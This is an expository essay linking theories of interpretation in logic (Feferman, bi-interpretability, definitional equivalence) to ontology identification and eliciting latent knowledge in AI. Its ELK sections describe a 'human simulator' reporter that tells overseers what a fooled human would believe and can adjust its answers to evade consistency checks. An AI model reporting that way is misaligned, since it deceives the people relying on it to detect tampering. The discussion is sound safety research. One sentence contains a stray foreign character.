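This is possible because the translation changes what counts as a number. $\neg\mathrm{Con}$ means that some number codes a proof of $0=1$. Its translation means that some object in the new domain does so under the new addition and multiplication. Since $\mathrm{Con}$ is true, the new domain contains extra objects that come after its copies of 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of these extra objects satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of $0=1$" although no such proof exists, so the false sentence $\neg\mathrm{Con}$ has a true translation. If Tess believed that arithmetic was inconsistent, she would be wrong even though Sam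 could prove the translation of everything in her theory.

Engler uses the theorem against an argument, attributed to the philosopher Crispin Wright, that interpretation preserves meaning because meaning is use, and use in mathematics is proof. On Engler's account, a sentence expresses the inconsistency of PA only if PA proves that it is equivalent to "there is a proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms". Any interpretation of PA + $\neg\mathrm{Con}$ in PA translates $\neg\mathrm{Con}$ into a sentence that PA proves. If that sentence still expressed inconsistency, PA would prove its own inconsistency, which it doesn't, because everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers. So no interpretation of PA + $\neg\mathrm{Con}$ in PA preserves the meaning of $\neg\mathrm{Con}$.

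Feferman's original proof used a device that also bears on meaning. With PA's axioms listed in order, an axiom is *safe* if it is consistent with all the earlier axioms taken together. Every axiom is safe, and PA can prove this of each one individually. PA also proves that the safe axioms are consistent as a whole, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and the last of these in the list would not be safe. "Axiom" and "safe axiom" apply to exactly the same sentences, and PA proves the right answer in every individual case, but it doesn't prove that the sentences described simply as "axioms" are consistent as a whole. A probe that sorts every example correctly could similarly miss the concept the researcher wanted.

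Interpretation does preserve some sentences. For theories that extend PA in the same language, Engler gives the general rule that $S$ interprets $T$ exactly when $S$ proves every theorem of $T$ of the form "every number passes this test", where a computer can run the test on any given number. $S$ must prove each such theorem with its ordinary meaning, as well as a translation of it. PA does not interpret PA + $\mathrm{Con}$, because $\mathrm{Con}$ has this form (a computer can check whether a given number codes a proof of $0=1$) and PA doesn't prove it.

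$\neg\mathrm{Con}$, by contrast, adds no new theorems of this form, as *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) shows in a few lines. If PA + $\neg\mathrm{Con}$ proves such a sentence $\pi$, then PA proves "if $\neg\mathrm{Con}$, then $\pi$". The next step can be carried out inside PA. If $\pi$ were provable but false, some number would fail the test, and PA could verify this, so $\neg\pi$ would be provable too. PA would then be inconsistent, which implies $\pi$, a contradiction. So PA proves "if $\pi$ is provable, then $\pi$", and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves $\pi$ itself.

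### Bi-interpretability

Bi-interpretability, unlike mutual interpretability, determines how one of Tess's sentences relates to the result of translating it into Sam's language and back. Inside a model $M$ of $T$, we build the internal model $N$ of $S$, and inside $N$ we build the internal model $M'$ of $T$. As Friedman and Visser define bi-interpretability, the same formula must, for every $M$, match the objects of $M$ one-to-one with those of $M'$ so that the same predicates hold of matching objects. The same must be true of the round trip that starts from $S$.

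Tess then gets back a sentence that her own theory proves equivalent to the original. Both interpretations are therefore faithful. If $S$ proves $\varphi^\tau$, then translating back gives a theorem of $T$ that is equivalent to $\varphi$, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

The standard example is Wilhelm Ackermann's coding of finite sets as numbers. To find the set that a number codes, write the number in binary and count the digit positions from the right, starting at 0. The positions that contain a 1 are the elements. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, with 1s in positions 0, 2 and 3, so it codes the set of 0, 2 and 3. These elements are codes too. The number 0 has no 1s, so it codes the empty set, $\varnothing$. The number 1 codes $\{\varnothing\}$, 2 (binary 10) codes $\{\{\varnothing\}\}$, and 3 (binary 11) codes $\{\varnothing,\{\varnothing\}\}$. Written out in full, 13 codes

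$$\{\,\varnothing,\;\{\{\varnothing\}\},\;\{\varnothing,\{\varnothing\}\}\,\}$$

"x is an element of y" becomes "the digit of y in position x is 1", which the language of arithmetic can express. To put 1 into the set that 13 codes, we change the digit in position 1 and get 1111, which is 15. We can also recover the number from the set:

$$\mathrm{code}(x)=\sum_{y\in x}2^{\mathrm{code}(y)}$$

For the set above, this gives $2^0+2^2+2^3=13$.

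To translate back, we can represent numbers as sets using the earlier construction, in which 0 is the empty set and the number after $y$ is the set containing $y$ and all of $y$'s elements. Translating from numbers to sets and back then changes the numbers. The number 3 becomes a set whose elements have the codes 0, 1 and 3, so its code is $2^0+2^1+2^3=11$. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 come back as 0, 1, 3, 11 and 2059. A formula of arithmetic matches each original number with its new version, so the originals can be recovered.

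The round trip that starts with sets needs more care, because every set must have a code. A set's code depends on the codes of its elements, which depend on the codes of their elements, and this process has to end. The obvious choice of set theory, ZF with the axiom of infinity replaced by its negation, does not guarantee that it ends. This theory has models with an endless chain, in which $x_0$ has the element $x_1$, $x_1$ has the element $x_2$, and so on. ZF has an axiom intended to forbid such chains, but it applies only when some set contains the whole chain, and in these models no set does.

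*On Interpretations of Arithmetic and Set Theory* (Kaye and Wong, 2007) corrects some errors in earlier work and identifies the missing axiom, which puts every set inside a transitive set, one that contains all the elements of its elements. An equivalent choice is induction on elements, which says that if a property holds of a set whenever it holds of all the set's elements, then it holds of every set. Either addition makes the match with PA exact. Without one of these additions, as Freire (2019) explains, the round trip produces a stronger set theory than the original, so a speaker who had left open whether endless chains exist would get back a theory that rules them out. A cleverer translation wouldn't help, because PA and the weaker set theory are not bi-interpretable, by a theorem of Enayat, Schmerl and Visser cited in *Variations on a Visserian Theme* (2017).

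Ali Enayat also proved that two different theories that extend ZF in the same language are never bi-interpretable. Albert Visser had already proved this for PA, as follows. Suppose $T$ and $S$ both extend PA and are bi-interpretable, and take $M$, $N$ and $M'$ as above. We can match the numbers of $M$ with those of $N$ from the bottom up, 0 with 0, 1 with 1 and so on, and induction in $M$ shows that every number of $M$ has a partner. So $N$ begins with a copy of $M$, and in the same way $M'$ begins with a copy of $N$. But some formula also matches $M$ with the whole of $M'$. If the copy of $M$ stopped partway up $M'$, we could use this formula to define a part of $M$ that contains 0 and the next number after each of its members but not every number, which contradicts induction. So $N$ is a copy of $M$, and the axioms of $S$ are true in $M$. Since the same argument works in the other direction,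 $T$ and $S$ have the same theorems. PA and PA + $\neg\mathrm{Con}$, although mutually interpretable, are therefore not bi-interpretable.

These results matter for deciding when a disagreement is only about words. In *Of Sheep and Wolves*, Meadows (2025) looks for a relation between set theories that is neither too strong nor too weak to capture a merely verbal dispute. The dispute over the continuum hypothesis would count as merely verbal if mutual interpretability were enough, whereas no dispute between different extensions of ZF would count if bi-interpretability were required.

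Freire and Hamkins show that different extensions of a weaker set theory, in the same language, can be bi-interpretable if we drop the axiom that the subsets of any set form a set. In one of their examples, the smaller of two structures contains only countable sets, whose elements are also countable, and so on all the way down. The larger one also allows sets of the smallest uncountable size. "Every set is countable" is true in the smaller structure and false in the larger one, but under certain assumptions the two are bi-interpretable, because a set of whole numbers can code a set of the smallest uncountable size. They also show that every model of ZF is bi-interpretable with a model of Ernst Zermelo's earlier set theory in which one of ZF's axioms, replacement, fails. So Tess and Sam could contradict each other word for word and still translate back and forth without loss.

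### Definitional equivalence

Definitional equivalence, or synonymy, requires the round trip to return exactly what we started with. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if adding definitions of $S$'s symbols to $T$, and of $T$'s symbols to $S$, gives the same theory. Friedman and Visser mention the theories of strict order ($<$) and weak order ($\le$) as a simple case. We can define $x\le y$ as "$x<y$ or $x=y$", and $x<y$ as "$x\le y$ and $x\ne y$". If we start with $x<y$ and apply both definitions, we get

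$$(x<y\;\vee\;x=y)\;\wedge\;x\neq y$$

which the theory of strict orders proves equivalent to $x<y$.

Two theories can be bi-interpretable without being definitionally equivalent. Suppose one theory has exactly two objects, named $a$ and $b$, and another has exactly three, named $a$, $b$ and $c$. The pairs $(a,a)$, $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ in the first theory can serve as the three objects of the second, and $a$ and $b$ in the second can serve as the two objects of the first. Both round trips return a definable copy of the original because every object has a name. But the theories are not definitionally equivalent, because adding definitions never changes how many objects there are.

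Friedman and Visser remark that natural examples of this gap are surprisingly hard to find, and their main theorem helps explain why. A theory is *sequential* if it can code any finite sequence of its objects as a single object, as arithmetic and set theory can. They prove that two bi-interpretable sequential theories are definitionally equivalent if both interpretations use single objects instead of tuples and leave "equals" unchanged. The domain of $N$ is then part of the domain of $M$ and also contains a copy of $M$. By the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, two collections that each fit one-to-one inside the other can be matched one-to-one with nothing left over. Friedman and Visser show that sequential theories can define such a matching, which lets us transfer the structure of $N$ to the whole domain of $M$. They also construct two sequential theories that are bi-interpretable but not definitionally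 equivalent, using interpretations of which only one changes the meaning of "equals".

Ackermann's coding can be made exact by letting every set, not just some sets, represent the number that codes it. The number 13 then translates to a set and back to 13. According to *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025), Kaye and Wong showed that PA and the corrected set theory are definitionally equivalent.

Meadows (2025) argues in *Found in Translation* that this kind of round trip plausibly preserves what expressions mean, because anything we can say in one language has an equivalent in the other. If Tess and Sam's theories are definitionally equivalent, discovering this is like the moment in a debate about definitions when both sides realize they have been arguing past each other.

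Even so, two theories can match exactly and be about different things. Li (2025), in *Theoretical Equivalence as Representational Equivalence*, gives an example from physics. A cart of mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, slowed by a resistance $b$, obeys

$$m\ddot{x}+b\dot{x}+kx=0$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\dot{x}$ its velocity and $\ddot{x}$ its acceleration. An electrical circuit obeys the same equation if $x$ is the charge, $m$ the inductance, $b$ the resistance and $k$ one divided by the capacitance. No formal relation between theories can tell the cart from the circuit if the equation is all that the theories contain. If the human theory of the cart consisted only of this equation, a network trained solely on circuits could satisfy it.

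Bi-interpretability and definitional equivalence would also be too strict for most networks, because both require a human account of the whole network. But the idea behind them, that translating a concept into another theory and back should preserve it, is useful even when the theories as a whole are not equivalent.

### A debate that changes its topic

*Translations Should Invert*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes what can go wrong when translating a sentence and then translating it back changes its meaning. In the post, Alice defends set theory and uses classical logic, while Bob defends a rival foundation for mathematics and uses intuitionistic logic, in which asserting a sentence requires a proof of it. Bob therefore doesn't accept "A or not A" for every sentence A, and he treats "not not A" as a weaker claim than A.

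Alice and Bob each have a good way to make sense of the other. Bob uses a translation due to Gödel that inserts double negations into Alice's sentences. Alice reads Bob's sentences as claims about what is provable. But these translations don't undo each other. When Alice argues for the axiom of choice, Bob translates it into a version with double negations and argues against that. Alice reads his reply as a claim about provability, adjusts her argument and answers. Bob then translates her answer, and each thinks the other keeps changing the subject.

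The drift is easy to see with "A or not A". Bob hears "not not (A or not A)", which he accepts. If Alice then reads this as a claim about provability, using another translation of Gödel's, it becomes

$$\Box\neg\Box\neg(\Box A\vee\Box\neg\Box A)$$

where $\Box$ means "it is provable that". In words, it is provable that there is no proof that A is neither provable nor provably unprovable. Alice never said anything like this.

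Both translations are faithful, meaning a sentence is a theorem exactly when its translation is. So even faithful translations in both directions don't guarantee that the round trip returns the original. Neither translation is a relative interpretation, however, because both change logical words such as "or", which Tarski's rules leave unchanged.

The post grew out of an argument about decision theory between its author and another person. The author had made a claim about agents who choose an action, and the other person answered in terms of agents who choose a probability for each action. To reply, the author had to treat choosing a probability as an action. The other person's next translation would then give probabilities over probabilities, and so on without end.

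Several commenters objected that Alice and Bob needn't drift. In classical logic a double negation changes nothing, and every step valid in ordinary intuitionistic logic is also valid classically, so Alice can take Bob's sentences at face value without bringing in provability. The author replied that this would give Alice a different translation from the one in the story and so repair the failure the post describes. The author also thought the problem could return if Bob argued *about* logic instead of within it. For example, intuitionists argue against accepting "A or not A" as a general law, but they don't assert its negation.

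I think the objection is right about Alice's sentences but not about Bob's. Suppose Bob says "A or not A" about an unsolved problem, meaning that he can settle it one way or the other. Alice takes this at face value and hears a triviality. When she repeats it, Bob adds double negations and hears something he would accept even without knowing how to settle the problem. The round trip preserves Alice's sentences but loses Bob's claim that he has a solution.

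One commenter recommended bi-interpretation as the solution and linked to Freire and Hamkins's paper. Another, who had seen many attempts to translate between programming languages, doubted that this is usually possible. If one language has lists and the other has only sets, we can make the translation reversible by first sorting each list and removing the duplicates, but this loses the order and repetitions, which the original speaker may have cared about.

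## Ontology identification as the search for an interpretation

Tess and Sam can each write down a theory and explain what its words mean. An AI system that learns its own model of the world comes with no such explanation. Its designers state goals and questions in words like "diamond", while the system makes predictions in terms that came out of training. Ontology identification is the task of finding what in the system's model corresponds to the designers' words. (An agent's ontology is the stock of objects, properties and relations in terms of which it models the world.)

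### Making diamonds

As a test case for this, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) asks for a formula for an agent that would create as much diamond as possible, given a computer too large to physically exist. Diamond is easier to define than most things people want. Another Arbital article, *Ontology identification problem*, measures it by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The例 example avoids disputes about human values, so the difficulty of connecting even a clear definition to an agent's model is easier to see.

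Suppose the programmers write the goal while the agent's model treats carbon atoms as basic objects without parts. The agent then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing labeled "carbon". The goal no longer refers to anything in the model. A chemist could repair it with a definition. *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus made of six protons and any number of neutrons held together by the strong force.

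This repair is a small relative interpretation, if the new theory's language can describe collections of particles. The domain formula picks out the collections that form an atom. "x is carbon" becomes "the nucleus of x has exactly six protons", and "x is bonded to y" becomes a longer condition about electrons. The chemist can write these formulas because chemists already understand both theories. For a trained AI system, we would need such formulas for a model that nobody designed.

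### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), restated the problem for machine learning. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out the plan. People then choose plans whose predicted video looks good.

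A plan can look good on video and still lose the diamond. For example, a thief might place a screen showing the untouched room in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor would have to account for the screen, so information about the theft should be somewhere in its internal state. The researchers therefore want to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

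People can train the reporter only on cases where they can tell what happened. To find out how this might go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the people use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend directly on which, plus the probabilities for each variable given the ones it depends on. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, whose value is what is there. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

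Two different reporters would then do equally well in training. The *direct translator* computes the human variable from the predictor's variables. It goes through the points in space until it finds the diamond, then checks whether that point is in the vault, in the pack or abroad. The *human simulator* uses only the plan and the video, and computes what a person would conclude from them. When people can tell what happened, both give the right answer. When the thief uses the screen, the direct translator's answer is "no" and the human simulator's is "yes".

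Errors in the training data make the problem worse, because if the labelers are fooled even once, the human simulator reproduces their mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues call the general problem of getting an AI to report what it has learned "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. They reserve "ontology identification" for the case where the AI reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human one, and the difficulty is finding the correspondence. ELK remains open, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) lists it among the objections to its own safety argument.

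### A translation small enough to write out

Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say in general what a direct translator should compute, or even why such a translation should exist. But they give one example in which the answer is clear, where the world is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

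The predictor models the individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1000-by-1000 region, and they explain these numbers with a theory of objects. An object of type A has four cells and stays still, while one of type D has five cells and moves diagonally.

The direct translator replaces each kind of object with a pattern of cells. Suppose that A is a two-by-two square. Then "there is an A at (x, y) at time t" becomes

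$$\mathrm{Alive}(x,y,t)\wedge \mathrm{Alive}(x{+}1,y,t)\wedge \mathrm{Alive}(x,y{+}1,t)\wedge \mathrm{Alive}(x{+}1,y{+}1,t)$$

together with the condition that the twelve cells around the square are dead. We can now prove the translation of a human law, that an A with nothing near it stays where it is. Each live cell has three live neighbors, namely the other three, so it survives. If the next ring of cells out is dead too, each of the twelve surrounding cells touches at most two live cells, so it stays dead. The square is therefore still there at the next step. The theory of cells proves the translation of a law about objects, as a relative interpretation requires.

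These facts about A fit more than one translation. Four live cells placed above, below, left and right of a dead one also stay still, so "A" could also mean this hollow pattern. The people in the example also believe that A's form out of random activity at a certain rate. Squares form from random debris far more often than hollow patterns do, so at most one of the two translations makes this law true.

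The predictor gives probabilities to many possible histories of the grid, so the direct translator's answer is a probability as well. For a sentence $\varphi$, it adds up the probabilities of the histories $w$ in which the translation of $\varphi$ is true:

$$P_{\text{translator}}(\varphi)=\sum_{w\,:\;\varphi^\tau\text{ is true in }w}P(w)$$

The human simulator works out what people would observe in each history, and then how probable they would consider $\varphi$ after observing it:

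$$P_{\text{simulator}}(\varphi)=\sum_{w}P(w)\,P_{\text{human}}\big(\varphi\mid \text{observations in }w\big)$$

The two agree if, in every history with positive probability, the observations would make people certain of the right answer. Training only on easy cases produces this situation.

### The reporter as a dictionary

Christiano and colleagues compare the direct translator to a dictionary. To look for a diamond, the translator might test whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor are equal. We can take this comparison literally in logic. The teacher's answers are sentences in a language with words such as "diamond" and "pedestal". The predictor's internal state is a structure whose objects are the variables and their values. The reporter assigns each word a condition on these objects, and training searches for an assignment that makes the teacher's answers true.

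More exactly, let $s_i$ be the predictor's state on run $i$, and let $\Gamma_i$ be the set of answers that the teacher gives about that run. Training looks for a single translation $\tau$ such that, for every run $i$,

$$\varphi^\tau\text{ is true in }s_i\text{ for every }\varphi\text{ in }\Gamma_i$$

Many translations may achieve this. We want the intended interpretation, which assigns "diamond" to whatever in the predictor's state represents diamonds. Another might assign it to whatever is pressing on the pedestal's pressure plate. If that was always the diamond in training, every training answer comes out true. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a plastic copy, the reporter's answer to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" is still "yes".

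This restatement is about the states of one predictor on particular runs, whereas relative interpretation is a relation between theories. One way to connect them is to let the network theory consist of every sentence that is true in all the states the predictor can reach. The network theory then proves a translated sentence exactly when that sentence is true in all these states, including those no teacher has looked at.

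Stating the target this way separates two easily confused goals, finding out what the predictor's state represents and finding out what is true. If the predictor mistakes a thief for a cleaner, even the intended dictionary yields "there is no thief". Christiano and colleagues therefore ask only that the reporter never give an answer that the model "knows" is worse than another. *Is ELK enough?* argues that this may not protect the diamond, because for some reasonable predictor designs the answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" would be "yes" wherever the diamond was, even with a direct translator and a plan that contained enough information to locate it.

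### Testing a dictionary by its consequences

As with the dimly lit cut glass, people's other beliefs about diamonds can expose a wrong dictionary. If "diamond" means "whatever is pressing on the plate", then "every diamond scratches glass" is false in any state in which the predictor represents a plastic copy there. We can discover this without knowing on which runs a thief made the swap. (The test does assume that "scratches glass" has the right translation. A dictionary could get two words wrong in ways that cancel out.)

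A question is a useful test of a dictionary only if the earlier answers leave it open. A dictionary that makes those answers true also makes true everything that follows from them by logic alone. If the teacher has already said "the diamond is on the pedestal and the door is shut", asking whether the door is shut adds nothing.

This test rules out the simplest form of the human simulator, which isn't a relative interpretation. It translates each sentence $\varphi$ as "a person who saw this video would believe $\varphi$". Suppose the video is too dark to show the pedestal. The person would then believe neither "the diamond is there" nor "the diamond is not there", so both translations are false. But Tarski's rule for "not" requires one translation to be the negation of the other, so exactly one of them should be true.

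Unfortunately, we can repair the simulator. Let it construct the scene that a person would consider most likely, with every detail filled in, and let "diamond" refer to the diamonds in that scene. The rules for "not", "and", "all" and "some" then hold. So do people's general beliefs, because the simulator used those beliefs to construct the scene. Every diamond in it consists of carbon and scratches glass. (Logicians have a general method for manufacturing dictionaries to fit any consistent set of answers, which a later section explains.)

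Checking whether human theorems are true under a translation therefore can't rule out this simulator. The check may even favor it when people's beliefs are slightly wrong, because a correct translation makes some of those beliefs false, while the imagined scene makes them all true.

Comparing answers across many runs may do better. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a thief is trying to steal the diamond. The vault stops the thief in 1% of runs, and in 1% it tampers with the camera so that nothing looks wrong. One innocent-looking action raises the probability of tampering to 49%, but people don't know this. When the vault takes that action, the diamond looks safe on about half of the videos. A person who sees such a video considers tampering and a real rescue equally likely. The two reporters then give these probabilities for runs that include the action:

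| | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

If tampering and safety were independent, they would occur together about as often as the product of their probabilities. The direct translator's figures fit this, but the human simulator's don't, because 25% of 25% is about 6%. The simulator attributes each video to one cause or the other, which creates a negative correlation absent from the predictor's model. The check isn't foolproof. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a reporter that has to pass it might learn to adjust its answers to hide the correlation.

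### No rule for picking the intended dictionary

Logicians often speak of the intended interpretation of a theory, for instance when they say that arithmetic is about 0, 1, 2 and so on. But the theory of structures and truth doesn't explain what makes one interpretation the intended one. So when we restate ontology identification in logical terms, we can describe what we are looking for, but we still need a way to recognize it.

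Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to favor the direct translator in training. One is to prefer the simpler reporter, on the grounds that a human simulator must contain a whole human theory, while a translator needs only a definition for each word. This can fail in the Game of Life, where the definition of an object lists all of its cells and so grows in proportion to the object's size. The human theory of how objects behave grows more slowly, so the human simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

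Another idea exploits the fact that the direct translator's dictionary is specific to its predictor. If we rearranged the predictor so that its 38th variable represented something else, the direct translator would produce gibberish, but the human simulator would still work as long as the video stayed the same. So we could penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. But a human simulator could escape the penalty by first checking that it is connected to the expected predictor, and answering nonsense if it isn't.

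The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then held a contest for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports that 32 of the 197 proposals won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. ARC grouped about 90% of the proposals into families and described a counterexample to each.

One prize went to the idea that a small change in the world should make only a small change in the answers. Suppose a thief puts the screen up faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. Little has changed since the ninth attempt, and the direct translator's answers hardly change, but the human simulator's answer to whether the diamond is there jumps from "no" to "yes". However, this test has to use the change in the predictor's state to measure the change in the world. If a predictor stores its model as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but can completely change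 what it represents, in which case the direct translator's answers would jump too.

The approach that Christiano and colleagues found most exciting is to examine *why* people's beliefs come out true under a dictionary. With the direct translator, they come out true because of how the predictor works. For example, its variables for the diamond at one minute and at the next might be strongly connected, which would explain why the diamond usually stays put. With the human simulator, they come out true because the reporter searches for a story that fits what people believe.

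In terms of relative interpretation, we would examine the proof of the translated theorem as well as check that one exists. If the proof uses only what the translation itself contains, it would work for almost any network, so we would learn nothing from it about this one. ARC's later plan for ELK develops the same idea. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes the plan as defining what an explanation is, finding explanations of a model's important behaviors, and checking whether one of them accounts for a given instance of a behavior. ARC considers finding the explanations the main technical risk.

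Ontology identification is difficult partly because only the human side gives feedback. When people learn to translate between two human languages, speakers of either one can point out mistakes. The predictor does not correct bad translations of its state, so training treats the human teacher's answers as always right. Experiments on the predictor could supply some of the missing feedback. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan to use such experiments. The planned AI system would be a modern version of the reporter, trained first on a large collection of experiments on another model, then on tasks with verified answers, and finally to answer questions about that model in ordinary language.

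### Demski and the radical interpreter

In *ELK Thought Dump*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski approaches the same problem through the philosophy of language. Demski takes ELK to be a question about what gives a belief its meaning, and finds that formal theories of truth don't answer it. Under Tarski's best-known condition on truth, "The moon is made of blue cheese" is true exactly when the moon is made of blue cheese, but this doesn't explain how the sentence comes to be about the moon.

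Philosophers study this with a thought experiment about a *radical interpreter*, who doesn't yet understand a language but has all the information needed to work out what it means. In the logical restatement, we have the words and the predictor's state and must find the dictionary. The radical interpreter also has the facts about the world, and so could check whether a variable in the predictor corresponds to real diamonds or only to diamonds on camera.

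Demski thinks an all-knowing interpreter makes the problem too easy. To describe such a being precisely, we would have to assume what reality ultimately consists of. Demski instead imagines Alice, an ordinary person with limited knowledge, who judges whether Bob's beliefs are true. She can compare them only with her own beliefs, so she first has to translate both into a shared language. For instance, people who face different ways mean different things by "on the left" but the same thing by "to the west".

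One of Demski's proposals is that a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks the event. A belief tracks an event well if it is likely when the event happens and unlikely when it doesn't. This proposal would count against the human simulator, whose answers stop tracking the diamond once the thief puts up the screen. But to apply it, we need a model of how the predictor's states correlate with events across all the ways the world might be. Demski acknowledges that building such a model already requires solving a translation problem between ontologies. Tracking also associates each belief with a set of probabilities instead of one definite meaning.

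Another proposal, which won one of ARC's prizes, requires the reporter to change the predictor's state as well as read it. When told "suppose the diamond were gone", the reporter must alter the state to match, and its answers to other questions should then change as people would expect. Demski found a counterexample to this too. A bad reporter could write "the diamond is gone" in one part of the predictor's state and simulate a person who has read that note. This reporter would look suspicious because it would read the same part of the state for every question. Causal abstraction also tests translations by intervening on a network's internal state.

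### Searching for interpretations automatically

Computer scientists have a more manageable version of the problem. In their field, an ontology is a formal vocabulary with axioms for its terms, and two programs that use different ontologies need a translation before they can exchange data. Gruninger and Kopena (2005), in *Semantic Integration through Invariants*, divide the work into generating mappings between logically equivalent concepts, checking whether the mappings are correct, and using them to translate. Methods at the time mostly compared the names of terms or their places in a hierarchy. Gruninger and Kopena wanted to compare the structures that satisfy the axioms and use that comparison to automate some or all of the matching. This requires detailed axioms, which they said most ontologies then under development lacked.

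Normann and Kutz's *Ontology Correspondence via Theory Interpretation* describes a program that searches directly for interpretations that map each symbol of one theory to a symbol of another. Trying every mapping is impractical because even 20 terms can be mapped to 100 terms in $100^{20}=10^{40}$ ways. For theories in ordinary first-order logic, there is also no algorithm that can always determine whether a given mapping is an interpretation.

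The program therefore takes a shortcut. It rewrites every axiom in a standard form and replaces the non-logical symbols with blanks, leaving a "skeleton". For example, "every violin is an instrument and a wooden object" has the same skeleton as "every whale is a mammal and a swimmer". The program then looks for sentences in the other theory with the same skeletons, and keeps the combinations of matches that translate each symbol the same way throughout. This is fast, but it can miss an interpretation if the other theory proves a translated axiom without containing a sentence that matches it.

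Normann and Kutz report tests on Mizar, a library of formal mathematics with about 4.5 million formulas in more than 45,000 theories. A search took about one second on average and found 60 interpretations for each theory. They don't say how many of these a mathematician would find useful.

Normann and Kutz had run only initial experiments on ontologies outside mathematics, and they expected many meaningless results. Many ontologies are just hierarchies of categories, and a small hierarchy usually fits inside a large one in several ways, even when their subjects are unrelated. If the human theory of diamonds said only that diamonds are gems and gems are minerals, it would map equally well onto a theory in which violins are instruments and instruments are artifacts. Normann and Kutz suggest letting the user fix some of the matches by hand, which is roughly what a teacher's labels do for a reporter.

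Their program also needs two lists of sentences to compare. To run such a search on a neural network, someone would first have to decide which statements about its weights and activations make up its theory.

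## What a network's theory could be

A trained network consists of numbers rather than axioms, so we need a rule that gives it a theory before we can ask whether that theory interprets the human theory of diamonds. The theory could contain every sentence that is true in every state the network can reach, every proposition the network believes, or every regularity that researchers have found with probes. The choice of rule can determine whether the network's theory interprets arithmetic.

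### Sentences true of all reachable states

Suppose a tiny network processes camera images of a pedestal, and its hidden state is two numbers, $x$ and $y$. A researcher has fitted a probe for "diamond present" with weights (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5. If the hidden state is (2, −1), the probe computes $1\times2+1\times(-1)=1$, which is above 0.5, so it classifies the diamond as present.

We can also read the probe as a definition. It then becomes the formula that translates "diamond present":

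$$\mathrm{Diamond}(x,y):\quad x+y>\tfrac12$$

A second probe, with weights (1, 0) and the same threshold, translates "something is on the pedestal":

$$\mathrm{Occupied}(x,y):\quad x>\tfrac12$$

Let the objects of the human theory be situations, and let its only axiom be that whenever the diamond is present, something is on the pedestal. Suppose the network can reach three states:

| State | $x+y$ | Diamond | Occupied |
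|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | yes | yes |
| (1, −1) | 0 | no | yes |
| (0, 0) | 0 | no | no |

With a domain formula $\mathrm{Reach}$ that picks out these three states, the axiom becomes

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\mathrm{Reach}(x,y)\to(x+y>\tfrac12\;\to\;x>\tfrac12)\big)$$

This is true because the only state with a diamond also has something on the pedestal. Without the domain formula it would be false, since (0, 1) satisfies "diamond" but not "occupied". If a reflection in the lens put the network into the state (0, 1) for even one picture in a million, the axiom would no longer be part of the network theory.

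So this rule is incomplete until we say which inputs count. They could be the training pictures, all photographs, or every possible grid of pixels. Nobody can check every possible input to a real network. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about $10^{45}$ possible inputs just ten tokens long.

### Why faithfulness asks too much

Two limits follow from this way of assigning a theory. Both are derivations made here, not results from the literature.

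An interpretation is faithful if the network theory proves a translated sentence only when the human theory proves the original. The table describes a single structure, and the set of all sentences true in one structure is complete. The human theory is incomplete because its one axiom does not settle whether the pedestal ever holds something other than the diamond. The state (1, −1) does settle this, so the network theory proves the translation of a sentence that the human theory doesn't prove, and the interpretation is not faithful.

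No other translation would help, because if the human theory proves neither $\varphi$ nor $\neg\varphi$, a complete network theory still proves either $\varphi^\tau$ or $\neg\varphi^\tau$ for any translation $\tau$.

We could avoid completeness by treating each state as a separate structure, as in the restatement of ontology identification, and keeping only the sentences true in all of them. "The diamond is present" is then open, because it is true in (2, −1) and false in (0, 0). But faithfulness then requires every sentence that people can't prove to be false in some reachable state. To be faithful, a network that had learned an undiscovered fact about diamonds would need a reachable state in which that fact was false. I think faithfulness is therefore the wrong requirement for such a network, which would fail it for having learned something that people don't know.

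### Arithmetic without loops

The other limit extends the earlier argument about real closed fields, in which a network theory that followed only from the weights and the laws of real arithmetic could not interpret Robinson's arithmetic Q. The same is true of the theory of all reachable states if the network is feed-forward, which means that each layer passes its numbers to later layers and never back. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write out every weight of a small example. One of its units takes two inputs and computes $h=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$. In the language of the real numbers, this is

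$$(x_1\ge x_2\wedge h=x_1-x_2)\;\vee\;(x_1<x_2\wedge h=0)$$

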